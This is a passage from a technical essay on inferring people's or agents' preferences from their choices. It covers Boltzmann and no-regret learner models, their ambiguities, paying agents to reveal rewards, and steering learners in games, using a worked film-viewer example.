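- The second compares the learner's actual probabilities with p*. Each choice adds at most 2β times the learner's largest error on that step, so the total is at most 2β · f(n).

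Dividing by n gives

E[KL(p_n‖p*)] ≤ [(|A|−1) · log(n+1) + 2β · f(n)] / n

For f(n) = √n, the sum over T steps is at most about 4β√T + ½(|A|−1)(log T)², which is within the conjectured order when β is fixed. The observer doesn't have to wait for every film to appear, because giving a very low reward to a film that hasn't appeared yet adds almost nothing to this measure.

If the learner's estimates are exact from the start, the total is much smaller. Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, quotes Paninski's result that the expected divergence after n choices is at most (|A|−1)/n. For three films, this bound adds up to about 20 over 10,000 evenings.

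As written, however, the first conjecture also covers learners with any α below 1, and it fails when α is above ¾. Suppose two learners' true rewards for B and C differ by 2δ, and both learners keep their estimates halfway between the two sets of rewards. Each is wrong by δ at every step, which the assumption allows if δ = T^(α−1). They behave identically, so the inequality used earlier for the two film viewers applies again. For one of the learners, the observer's total error is at least of order β²δ²T = β²T^(2α−1). At α = 0.9 this grows as T^0.8, which is faster than √T.

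The argument for the first conjecture also works for the second when applied separately to the visits to each state. If the learner's errors in each state add up to at most the square root of the number of visits to that state, the argument with the weights from Proposition 6 gives an expected total of order |S| · (β + |A|) · √T.

### From KL divergence to the best action

Abdel Sadek and colleagues want a bound on the KL divergence partly because it would also limit the best-response distance. Proposition 4 states that if the total KL divergence is at most f(T), the best-response distance is at most of order f(T). The published proof gives a weaker result. It bounds the distance by

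(T/β) · log((1 + |A|δ)/(1 − |A|δ)), where δ = √(f(T)/(2T))

For small δ, this bound is about (|A|/β) · √(2T · f(T)), which is of order √(T · f(T)). If f(T) = √T, the bound is of order T^(3/4) instead of √T. The average loss still goes to zero, but more slowly.

The weaker order is the right one when rewards are nearly tied. Suppose a viewer has only two films, A is better by 0.01, and β = 5. If an observer guesses every evening that B is better by a tiny amount, its KL divergence is about 0.0003 per evening, or 3.1 over 10,000 evenings. Its best-response distance over the same evenings is 100, about 32 times the divergence. With a gap of 0.001, the distance would be about 320 times the divergence, so no fixed multiple of the divergence bounds the distance for every gap.

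Proposition 4 is correct if the constant may depend on the gaps. For any given rewards, every guess with the wrong favourite has a KL divergence above some fixed positive minimum, so if the total divergence is f(T), the number of such guesses is at most proportional to f(T).

Proposition 5 gives a more direct route. If no guessed reward is off by more than x, the reward of the observer's top-ranked film is at most 2x below that of the best film. The best-response distance is therefore at most twice the total error in the guessed rewards, plus 1 for each evening before every film has appeared. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list this case as open, but for a fixed β and f(T) = √T, their proposition already gives a bound of order √(T log T).

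## When people do not choose as the Boltzmann model says

The observer must divide the log ratios by β to get the viewer's gaps, but can't determine β from the choices alone. The Boltzmann rule depends only on the product of β and the rewards, so a viewer with double the β and half the rewards would choose each option with the same probability. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in games, where an observer can't tell a highly rational player with little at stake from a highly irrational one with a lot at stake.

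The table shows what an observer infers about the B-leaning viewer, whose true β is 5, under three assumptions about β. The observer has watched long enough to know the choice probabilities, and it fixes the sum of the rewards at 2.

| Assumed β | Gap of B | Gap of C | Guess for (A, B, C) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.60 | (1.33, 0.93, −0.27) | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | (1, 0.8, 0.2) | 0 |
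| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | (0.83, 0.73, 0.43) | 0.23 |

Every row has the films in the right order, and C's gap is always four times B's, so an observer that only needs to know what to offer when A leaves doesn't need β. But more data doesn't reduce the largest error, so its total grows in proportion to T, as it can for a learner known only to be no-regret. With an assumed β of 10, the total is about 2,300 over 10,000 evenings. Proposition 5 avoids this because Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the observer the right β.

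The scale matters when the observer has to compare one person's preferences with another's. Suppose Maya and Tom share a screen and A is unavailable. Maya picks B over C with log-odds of 3, and Tom picks C over B with log-odds of 1. If both have a β of 5, B is worth 0.6 more than C to Maya and 0.2 less to Tom, so B is the better choice for the two of them. But if Tom chooses more carelessly, with a β of 1, the same log-odds mean that C is worth 1.0 more than B to him, so C is the better choice.

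Fixing the sum of the rewards doesn't separate β from the scale, because it sets only the constant. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses a stronger convention, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. If the log-odds of choosing a film rise by 3 for each unit of comedy and by 1 for each unit of action, the weights must be 0.75 and 0.25, and β must be 4. This works only if the options differ in enough ways to reveal every weight. It also gives everyone's weights the same total, so it would settle the comparison between Maya and Tom by convention.

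### Errors that follow something other than value

So far, the viewer has made bad choices less often than good ones. Suppose instead that the service lists C first, and that on 30 per cent of evenings the B-leaning viewer plays whatever is listed first. On the other evenings, the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 5. Over 1,000 evenings, they watch A about 505 times, B 186 times and C 309 times.

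The log-ratio formula gives log(505/186)/5 = 0.20 for B's gap, which is right. For C's gap it gives log(505/309)/5 = 0.10 instead of 0.80, so the observer concludes that the viewer prefers C to B. If A then left the catalogue and the service offered C in its place, the viewer would lose 0.6 every evening compared with watching B.

The observer used the right β here, and neither using a different positive β nor observing more evenings would have corrected the order. For this viewer, the order of B and C flips once they play the top film on more than about 20 per cent of evenings.

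Rawat and Rust warn that a model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. Checking that the log-odds add up across several catalogues detects some biases but not others. For example, if an eye-catching poster makes the viewer choose as though C were worth 0.9, their choices in every catalogue will be exactly those of a Boltzmann viewer with rewards (1, 0.8, 0.9).

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies such biases in choices between two options, using the model

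log-odds of a over b = η + β · [R(a) − R(b)]

Here η is a default, such as a pull towards the option listed first, and β measures how much attention the person pays to the difference in value. Both can vary from pair to pair. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, there are defaults that reproduce the observed choices exactly. If a person chooses two options about equally often, the options could therefore be about equally good, or the person could have missed a large difference between them.

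Uneven attention can reverse the fitted ranking even when there are no defaults and the better option wins most of the time in every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, but A's merits are hard to notice. At one setting, people pick A 60 per cent of the time over either B or C, and pick B over C 88 per cent of the time. The best-fitting Boltzmann model ranks B above A because B's clear wins over C outweigh its narrow losses to A.

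The log-odds in this example don't add up, and Xing found the same pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. The mismatch was larger than sampling noise could explain, so no single score per model can reproduce the votes. (Pooling voters with different tastes can also cause this, so limited attention may not be the only reason.)

People can also make errors while working out what each option is worth, but the Boltzmann rule adds randomness only after that calculation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect Boltzmann learner would have to estimate every value perfectly, so the model doesn't account for the limits of human reasoning. They leave more realistic learners to future work.

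This problem is worse when choices have consequences, because the values are harder to work out. In the sequel example, a viewer who thinks only about tonight chooses as though A were better by 0.2, although B is better by 0.5 overall. An observer who knew the other rewards and assumed that the viewer was thinking ahead would conclude that the sequel was worth 0.2 instead of 0.9.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested an observer on simulated people with short-sightedness and other biases. The observer inferred their rewards far less accurately when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice with a β of 10 than when it knew their biases.

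An observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot watches a shopper who can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages. If the robot doesn't account for this, it infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the shopper's choice is the worst, under their true rewards, of the options the robot assumes they considered, and the robot's beliefs shift towards the opposite rewards.

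### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in general form. They call any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, such as the Boltzmann rule with a β of 5, a planner. A person's planner contains all of their rationality and biases. The observer sees only the person's behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

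Their Theorem 1 shows that behaviour alone places no limit on the reward function. For any reward function, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. A viewer who always watches A could be any of these:

- a creature of habit who doesn't care about any film and always plays A
- a perfectly rational viewer who gets 1 from A and 0 from everything else
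- a perfectly perverse viewer who gets −1 from A and 0 from everything else, and always picks the worst film

The same ambiguity arises for the Boltzmann viewer. Rewards of (−1, −0.8, −0.2) with a β of −5 give exactly the same choice probabilities as rewards of (1, 0.8, 0.2) with a β of 5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues exclude the first case by requiring β to be zero or more. This assumption is sensible, but no viewing history could establish it. The no-regret condition is a weaker assumption of the same kind.

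More observation doesn't remove this ambiguity. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, but whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Their argument against relying on it has four steps:

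1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, and this takes only a short program. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Short programs can also build the three absurd explanations above directly from the behaviour, so these are close to being the simplest possible.
3. A realistic pair has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
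4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's true preferences from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann present the third step as a conjecture supported by examples. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the true pair a very short description. But the fourth step doesn't depend on the third, and it is enough by itself to rule out simplicity as a general solution.

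### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope for inferring preferences, but they argue that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. For the film service, one assumption might be that being first on the list doesn't make a film more enjoyable.

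Looking at how a person decides could also help us infer their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her action is the same in both cases, but the algorithm behind it is different. Reading her preferences from the algorithm requires knowing what its parts stand for, which is hard if the algorithm is in a human brain.

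Another approach is to study people's biases in tasks where the observer knows the rewards. Suppose the service awards the viewer 1, 0.8 or 0.2 points for choosing A, B or C, and finds that they still play the top film out of habit on 30 per cent of evenings. It can then subtract 300 of the 309 viewings of C in the example above. The remaining 9 give a gap of log(505/9)/5 = 0.81, which is almost exactly right. But the service has to assume that the viewer tried to earn points, and that the habit is equally strong when they choose for pleasure. It can't check the second assumption from the choices alone, because it doesn't know what the viewer enjoys.

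Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that earlier researchers who tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks found it difficult without prior knowledge.

Asking people to compare options doesn't avoid the ambiguity either, because answering a question is also behaviour. Xing's result about defaults and attention applies directly to such answers. But an observer could also record response times and eye movements. Using data from a perceptual task, Xing shows that these can add information that the choices lack.

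### How much a wrong model costs

The general result allows for any planner, however strange. Several experiments have tested how badly observers do when their model of the person is wrong in more ordinary ways.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people who gave a robot feedback on navigation tasks. The robot first estimated β from tasks with four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five pieces of feedback. When the simulated people were very error-prone, the robot did much better with the fitted β than with the usual default of 1, and nearly as well as with the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

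This is consistent with the table above, where a wrong β preserved the order of the films, because the table assumes plenty of data. With little data, an observer that overestimates β treats each mistake as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose the B-leaning viewer's true β is 1. About one time in three, the first film other than A that they watch is C. That one viewing makes the C-leaning viewer 1.8 times as likely as the B-leaning one if the observer uses the right β, but about 160,000 times as likely if it assumes a β of 20. Hundreds of evenings would correct the observer's error, but five probably wouldn't.

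A fitted β also reduced the robot's losses when the simulated people were systematically short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme outcomes, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than one with an exact model of the person's bias. For one very short-sighted person, the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour almost perfectly, but too many reward functions fitted equally well.

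Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. The participants pursued rewards the researchers had given them, so the study doesn't show how to measure β for someone's own tastes.

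Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose true rewards are very far from the observer's estimate. Such a person is unlikely in practice, because their behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

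They also prove a more reassuring result. It assumes that choice probabilities respond smoothly to the rewards, so that an action that loses appeal as a reward rises doesn't regain it as the reward rises further. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · KL

where KL is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed model, and c measures how sharply the choices distinguish between rewards. Improving the model therefore tightens the limit on the error. The constant can matter a great deal, though. If the film viewer plays the top film on only 5 per cent of evenings, the divergence is about 0.05. The observer still estimates C's gap as 0.48 instead of 0.80, because this viewer would otherwise watch C so rarely that a few extra viewings have a large effect.

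Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were still learning to land a spacecraft in a video game. The error in the inferred reward was larger for learners who were further from mastering the task, but small departures from the model caused only small errors. They also had ten people play the game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The observer's estimate of the reward improved as its model moved from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these people. In each of these experiments, the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, which is easier than ranking and valuing a whole catalogue.

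In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when most of the data are biased. They trained a language model on simulated choices between pairs of answers, where three out of four choices favoured an answer reflecting a known bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. With a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the trained model gave the unbiased answer about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training. As in the example with C at the top of the list, no single positive β could correct the bias when most of the choices favoured it.

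Horter and colleagues instead gave each choice its own β. A second language model judged how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and the choices it judged more likely to be biased got a lower β, so they counted less. The trained model then gave the unbiased answer 67.6 per cent of the time. The improvement depended on how well the second model recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it did little better than guessing.

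The judge supplies the normative assumption here, since it decides which choices not to take at face value. Second-guessing a choice is easier to defend when someone commits a fallacy on a question with a correct answer than when they express a taste in films. Horter and colleagues mention the risk of paternalism.

### Bringing people closer to the model

An observer that can talk to people could try to bring their answers closer to the model instead of adapting the model to them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned the rewards in a simple delivery game, then compared pairs of short routes. In one model, people prefer the route that collects more reward, while in another they prefer the route with less regret, meaning the one whose moves are closer to the best available.

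The researchers tried three ways of influencing the answers:

| Change | People per group | Effect on answers | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's total reward or regret | 39 to 43 | closer to either model | better for both |
| Teaching people to use one of the models | 10 | closer to either model | better for regret, worse for total reward |
| Changing only the question | 9 | slightly closer to total reward; no clear effect for regret | better for both |

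Showing people the numbers is impossible in practice, because the observer would already need to know the rewards. Teaching people is feasible, but it didn't always carry over to a new game. People who had learned to add up rewards kept doing so, but the choices of those who had learned to calculate regret came no closer to the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired them out.

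Changing the question is the easiest method, but it had unpredictable effects. In a version of the game where moves could have random results, the researchers asked people which route they would "prefer to start with", to get them to consider both the reward collected and how promising the final position was. The answers didn't move significantly towards the model based on those two factors, but they did move significantly towards the regret model.

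The researchers could measure these effects because they had set the rewards themselves. With a viewer's own taste in films, they would have no known rewards to check against, so it would be harder to tell whether a new question had made the answers more accurate or just different.

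## Recovering hidden preferences by changing what the learner faces

A viewing history from a fixed catalogue shows which film the viewer likes best, because the viewer must find it to keep regret low. If the service removes films or pays the viewer to watch some of them, it can make a different film the best option, which the viewer must then find too. The service can therefore learn more of the viewer's preferences without a model of how the viewer explores.

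Suppose it withdraws A on some evenings, and the viewer's total loss on those evenings, compared with watching the best film still available, is at most 100. A B-leaning viewer loses 0.6 each time they watch C instead of B, so they can do this at most 166 times. Likewise, a C-leaning viewer can watch B at most 166 times. After 333 evenings without A, the viewer prefers whichever film they watched more often. If the loss after N such evenings is instead at most √N, eleven evenings are enough.

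The limit has to be small compared with the number of evenings on which A is missing. If A is missing on only 50 evenings, a viewer who picks the worse film every time loses 30 in total, which is within an overall limit of 100.

With a longer catalogue, the service can repeatedly remove the favourite and wait for the viewer to settle on a new one. This ranks ten films with nine menus, whereas offering every pair would take 45. Near-ties stay unresolved for as long as the regret limit allows.

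Changing the menu reveals only the order in which a viewer ranks the films. A viewer with the milder rewards (1, 0.9, 0.6) who always takes the best available film makes the same choices as a B-leaning viewer from every possible menu. To measure how much more a viewer likes one film than another, the service has to offset the difference with something of known size, such as money.

### Why raising the payment until the viewer switches doesn't work

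*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang et al.) studies an observer, called the principal, that can pay the agent. In every round, the principal attaches a payment to each action. The agent chooses without seeing that round's payments, then receives its own reward plus the payment for the action it chose. The model assumes that reward and payment add up, so a payment of 0.2 exactly offsets a gap of 0.2 in reward between two actions.

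The service can measure B's gap by raising the payment for B until the viewer switches from A to B, if the viewer responds only to the current payment. But a no-regret learner may also respond to past payments. Suppose the service pays nothing for 1,000 evenings, and a B-leaning viewer always picks the film that would have given the highest total so far. A's total is then 200 higher than B's. If the service now pays 0.5 for B, B becomes better by 0.3 per evening, but its total will take another 667 evenings to catch up. Until then the viewer keeps watching A, and the service would wrongly conclude that B's gap is more than 0.5. The viewer still has no regret, because no single film would have done better than A over the whole period.

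A viewer who adapts quickly causes a different problem. Suppose the service pays 0.7 for B on 500 evenings and nothing on the next 500. A B-leaning viewer who picks the better film each time collects 750 + 500 = 1,250. Always watching B would have given 1,150 and always watching A 1,000, so the viewer's regret is −100. They could give up 100 in reward over the following evenings and still have no regret overall, so their choices on those evenings needn't reflect their preferences.

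### Paying so as to minimise the viewer's total reward

Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by treating the payments as moves in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The viewer tries to maximize enjoyment plus payment, and the service tries to minimize that sum. The payments must average 1 per film, and each must lie between 0 and 2.

Under these rules, the service does best by making all the films equally attractive. If payments left one film better than the others, the viewer could choose it and collect more than the average. The service must therefore pay more for the films the viewer likes less, so each payment is a constant minus the film's reward. For the B-leaning viewer, the payments are (0.67, 0.87, 1.47), which bring each film's reward plus payment to 1.67. For the C-leaning viewer, they are (0.67, 1.47, 0.87).

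The service can find these payments without knowing the rewards. After each evening, it lowers the payment for the film the viewer just watched by √(m/T), where m is the number of films and T is the number of evenings, and then raises all the payments equally to bring their average back to 1. For three films and 10,000 evenings, the step is about 0.017. The table shows what happens if a B-leaning viewer already knows the films and responds to the payments at once.

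| Evenings so far | Payment for A | Payment for B | Payment for C | Best film, payment included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A |
| 12 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.07 | B |
| 81 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.47 | all about equal |

From then on, the viewer watches each film on about a third of the evenings. The viewing counts no longer reveal their preferences, but the payments do. The two gaps are the amounts by which the payments for B and C exceed A's, 0.2 and 0.8.

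If the viewer reacts slowly, the payments overshoot and swing back. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the average payment over all T rounds. To see why the average is reliable, subtract a constant from the rewards so that they average zero, and call the result u. Suppose the viewer's regret is at most C√T for some constant C. Two limits then apply:

- Because the viewer has low regret, no film's u plus its average payment exceeds what the viewer actually collected per evening by more than C/√T.
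- The service's rule for changing payments is itself a no-regret algorithm. It keeps what the viewer collects, measured with u, to at most 1 + √(m/T) per evening.

So no film's total can be above 1 by more than (C + √m)/√T. The totals of the m films average exactly 1, so none can be far below 1 either, and for every film

|average payment + u − 1| ≤ (m − 1) · (C + √m)/√T

With three films, C = 1 and 10,000 evenings, the error is at most 0.055. About 190 evenings are enough to determine whether the viewer prefers film B or film C. Estimating every value to within 0.01 takes about 300,000 evenings.

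Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, an accuracy of ε can be reached in order (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds. They also prove that no method can always succeed in fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds, which is 2,500 for C = 1 and ε = 0.01.

The information is expensive because, once the payments settle, the viewer receives an average of 1 per evening, as much as their favourite film is worth to them. Zhang and colleagues show that the smallest possible total payment is proportional to the smallest possible number of rounds, so for a given number of rounds, a better scheme could reduce the total by at most a constant factor.

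The method also needs a stronger guarantee from the viewer than the passive results did. A viewer who watches A every evening whatever happens has no regret while the rewards are fixed. But under this scheme, the payment for A would fall to zero and those for B and C would rise to 1.5, so a B-leaning viewer who kept watching A would lose 1.3 every evening. The viewer's regret must stay low for any sequence of payments. Hartline shows that no deterministic rule achieves this, because an opponent that can predict the next choice can always put the reward somewhere else. The viewer therefore has to choose partly at random.

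Measuring the gaps in money also fixes the scale that the Boltzmann model left undetermined. It doesn't make Maya's gaps comparable with Tom's, though, since the same payment may matter more to one of them.

### Several agents, fresh starts and sequential games

When several agents affect each other's rewards, the principal has to keep the others' choices fixed while it studies one agent. Suppose two flatmates each pick a film, and the principal wants to know how the first ranks the films when the second watches A. The principal tells the second flatmate to watch A and pays 2 for doing so, which is enough to outweigh any preference. It then runs the payment scheme on the first flatmate. It repeats this for each of the second flatmate's other choices, and swaps the roles to learn the second flatmate's preferences.

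These instructions also separate one test from another. Without them, an agent waiting its turn could build up large negative regret, as in the example of the 1,250, and its later choices would be uninformative for a long time. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that, for each instruction, each agent has low regret over the rounds with that instruction. They need poly(M)/ε² rounds, where M is the number of possible combinations of actions.

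Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, base their whole method on such fresh starts. Before each test, the principal gives the agent a new context, which is a label the agent sees before choosing, and the agent starts learning afresh under that label. Raising and lowering the payment then does reveal the agent's preferences.

To measure C's gap for the B-leaning viewer, the principal starts from the range 0 to 1 and tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for C. If the viewer's regret in a test of N rounds is at most √N, each of these tests takes 256 rounds. At 0.25, C is still worse than A by 0.55, so the viewer can pick it at most 29 times. Yorulmaz and Başar count any action the agent takes in less than a quarter of the rounds as not the best, which here implies that C's gap is at least 0.17. The test at 0.75 may be inconclusive, because C is then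 only 0.05 worse than A. But at least one of the two payments is always far enough from the true gap to give a clear result. Each pair of tests shrinks the range by at least a sixth, and the principal keeps running longer pairs until the range is narrow enough.

Each test relies on the earlier result that a gap is at most regret divided by the number of tries, applied here to rewards that the principal has altered.

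For one agent with m actions, the number of rounds is of order mC²/ε², so it grows with m instead of m³. For small m, this is not an improvement in practice. With three films, C = 1 and an accuracy of 0.01, their formulas give a limit of about 50 million rounds, compared with 300,000 above. By these worst-case limits, their method becomes faster at about forty actions. The improvement is much larger with n agents, where the number of rounds is of order MC²n³/ε², while they calculate that the earlier method's bound contains a term in M⁵.

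The results also cover sequential games, in which the principal sees only the path that play took. For each decision point, the principal learns how much better one action is than another if everyone follows a given plan afterwards. In the example with the sequel, the principal learns the difference of 0.5 between B's total value and A's, but not the rewards themselves. The bound is larger for decision points that are rarely reached. If the plan leads to one only a tenth of the time, the bound rises by a factor of 100. The number of plans is another obstacle, since a game with ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,024.

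These results assume that the learner starts afresh with every new label. This is plausible for software that keeps separate records for each label, but a person would probably remember last week's payments whatever label the service put on this week's. The principal must also know C to decide how long each test should be, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method for one agent requires neither knowledge of C nor labels.

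### A player that can only vary its own moves

Many observers can't pay the learner, but their own actions affect what it receives. For example, a company setting prices against a competitor's learning algorithm can try different prices to see how the algorithm responds, but each experiment may cost the company profit.

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study an optimiser that knows its own payoffs but not the learner's. They judge it against the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn per round by committing to a fixed mix of moves when the follower gives its best reply and breaks ties in the leader's favour. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed that, under mild conditions, an optimiser that knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner.

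Without that knowledge, no optimiser can always succeed. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove this with two games in which the optimiser chooses top or bottom and the learner chooses left or right. The optimiser's payoffs are the same in both games. In each cell, the first number is for left and the second for right. (The entries of 0.1 can be any small positive number.)

| Optimiser's move | Optimiser's payoffs | Learner's payoffs, game 1 | Learner's payoffs, game 2 |
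|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In game 1, the learner prefers right whatever the optimiser does, so the optimiser should play bottom, which earns 0.1 per round. In game 2, the learner prefers left when the optimiser plays top. The optimiser can earn 0.5 per round by mixing top and bottom equally, which makes left a best reply.

Suppose the learner always plays right. An optimiser that does well in game 1 plays bottom almost every time. In game 2 it sees the same behaviour from the learner, so it again plays bottom and earns 0.1 per round instead of 0.5, a shortfall of about 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. The learner has almost no regret in either game, since right is its best reply to bottom. As with films B and C, the preference that separates the two games matters only in a situation that hardly ever arises.

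A learner that always played right would have high regret against an optimiser that often played top. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar therefore have the learner track how much the optimiser has given up by playing top. If the total passes a threshold, the learner switches to a standard no-regret algorithm. They set the threshold high enough that an optimiser that does well in game 1 will rarely reach it, but low enough that the learner's average regret still goes to zero.

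The result is possible because the threshold depends on the optimiser's method. In the proof, the learner's regret limit is set after the amount the optimiser is willing to explore. If the optimiser knew the limit in advance, it could tell these two games apart. Suppose the learner's regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds. If the optimiser starts with a little over 20,000 rounds of top, the learner can choose left at most 10,000 times in game 1 and right at most 1,000 times in game 2, so its more frequent choice identifies the game. This test takes about 2 per cent of the rounds.

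Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, obtain positive results by placing stronger conditions on the learner. One condition is that its regret must be low at every point in time, growing more slowly than t raised to some fixed power below 1. The learner in the impossibility proof doesn't meet this condition, because it may lose in every round until the count reaches the threshold. When the condition holds, the optimiser can find the learner's best reply to a given mix by playing that mix until it dominates the learner's history. Each such test must last several times as long as all the play before it. If the history has to grow tenfold each time, five tests lengthen it from 100 rounds to 10 million.

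This exponential growth disappears if the learner's regret is low over every stretch of rounds and not just from the start, as with the common algorithm online gradient descent. The optimiser then needs only polynomially many rounds in the number of questions. For ordinary no-regret learners, Brown and colleagues show that the growth is sometimes unavoidable. They construct games in which the optimiser needs exponentially many rounds in the number of its actions against one particular learner that favours actions with good past totals. In the same games, polynomially many are enough against any learner with no swap regret, meaning one that couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. (The general method also assumes that no best reply is confined to a tiny range of the optimiser's mixes.)

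Knowing the learner's update rule helps too. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give two examples:

- If the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the better reply to the optimiser's last move, one round answers one question. The optimiser can search for the mix at which the direction of the shift reverses.
- If the learner uses mirror ascent, a family of gradually adjusting algorithms, with a known step size and formula, each change in its choice probabilities reveals its payoffs against the optimiser's last move, up to a constant. Noise in the updates averages out over repeated trials.

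Both examples require the optimiser to see the learner's choice probabilities.

Once the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs well enough, it should play slightly off the ideal mix. In game 2, the learner is exactly indifferent when the optimiser plays top half the time, so it could choose right without regret. If the optimiser plays top 55 per cent of the time, the learner loses 0.1 each time it chooses right. With a regret limit of 100 over 10,000 rounds, the learner can choose right at most 1,000 times, and the optimiser earns at least about 4,100 of the ideal 5,000.

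To get the Stackelberg value, the optimiser doesn't need to know the learner's full payoffs, only which of the optimiser's own mixed strategies make each reply best for the learner. These stay the same if all the learner's payoffs double, so in general the optimiser can't learn the scale of those payoffs from its own moves, as it can by offering payments. Doing better than the Stackelberg value is harder. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that even if the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs and update rule, planning a nearly optimal sequence of moves is computationally intractable in general, unless P = NP.

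### Auctions and other natural experiments

Sometimes the learner's situation varies without the observer changing it. A company that bids for advertising space faces different rival bids in every auction, so the best bid changes too. The method for bidding data mentioned earlier, which Hartline credits to Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), can use this variation.

A simple auction shows how this works. The winner pays the highest rival bid, which is 2 in 40 per cent of auctions, 4 in 30 per cent, 6 in 20 per cent and 8 in 10 per cent. A bidder who always bids 5 wins 70 per cent of the time and pays an average of 2.0 per auction, counting the auctions it loses as zero. Let v be what winning is worth to the bidder and r its average regret. No other fixed bid can have done better by more than r:

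v · (extra share of wins) − (extra cost) ≤ r

A bid of 7 would have won another 20 per cent of auctions at an extra cost of 1.2, so v is at most 6 + 5r. A bid of 3 would have won 30 per cent fewer and saved 1.2, so v is at least 4 − 3.3r. If the bidder has no regret, v is between 4 and 6. If the average regret r is 0.1, v is between about 3.7 and 6.5.

The observer doesn't know r, so the result is a set of possible pairs of v and r. The upper limit on v comes from auctions that the bidder lost and could have won by bidding more. If the highest rival bid had been 4 every time, the bidder would have won every auction, and the data would show only that v is at least about 4. As with payments, prices let the observer measure v in money.

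Changing what follows from each action can resolve the ambiguity of potential shaping. In the earlier example, withdrawing the sequel would do this. The shaping term depends on which state comes next, so shaped rewards that explain the viewer's behaviour under one set of consequences will usually fail to explain it under another.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this idea to agents who care about each other's rewards. Each agent's reward is its own enjoyment plus the average enjoyment of the others in its group, weighted by its altruism. If a flatmate keeps choosing C, the observer can't tell whether they like C or are being kind to someone who does. Watching the flatmate with a different companion helps to separate the two explanations.

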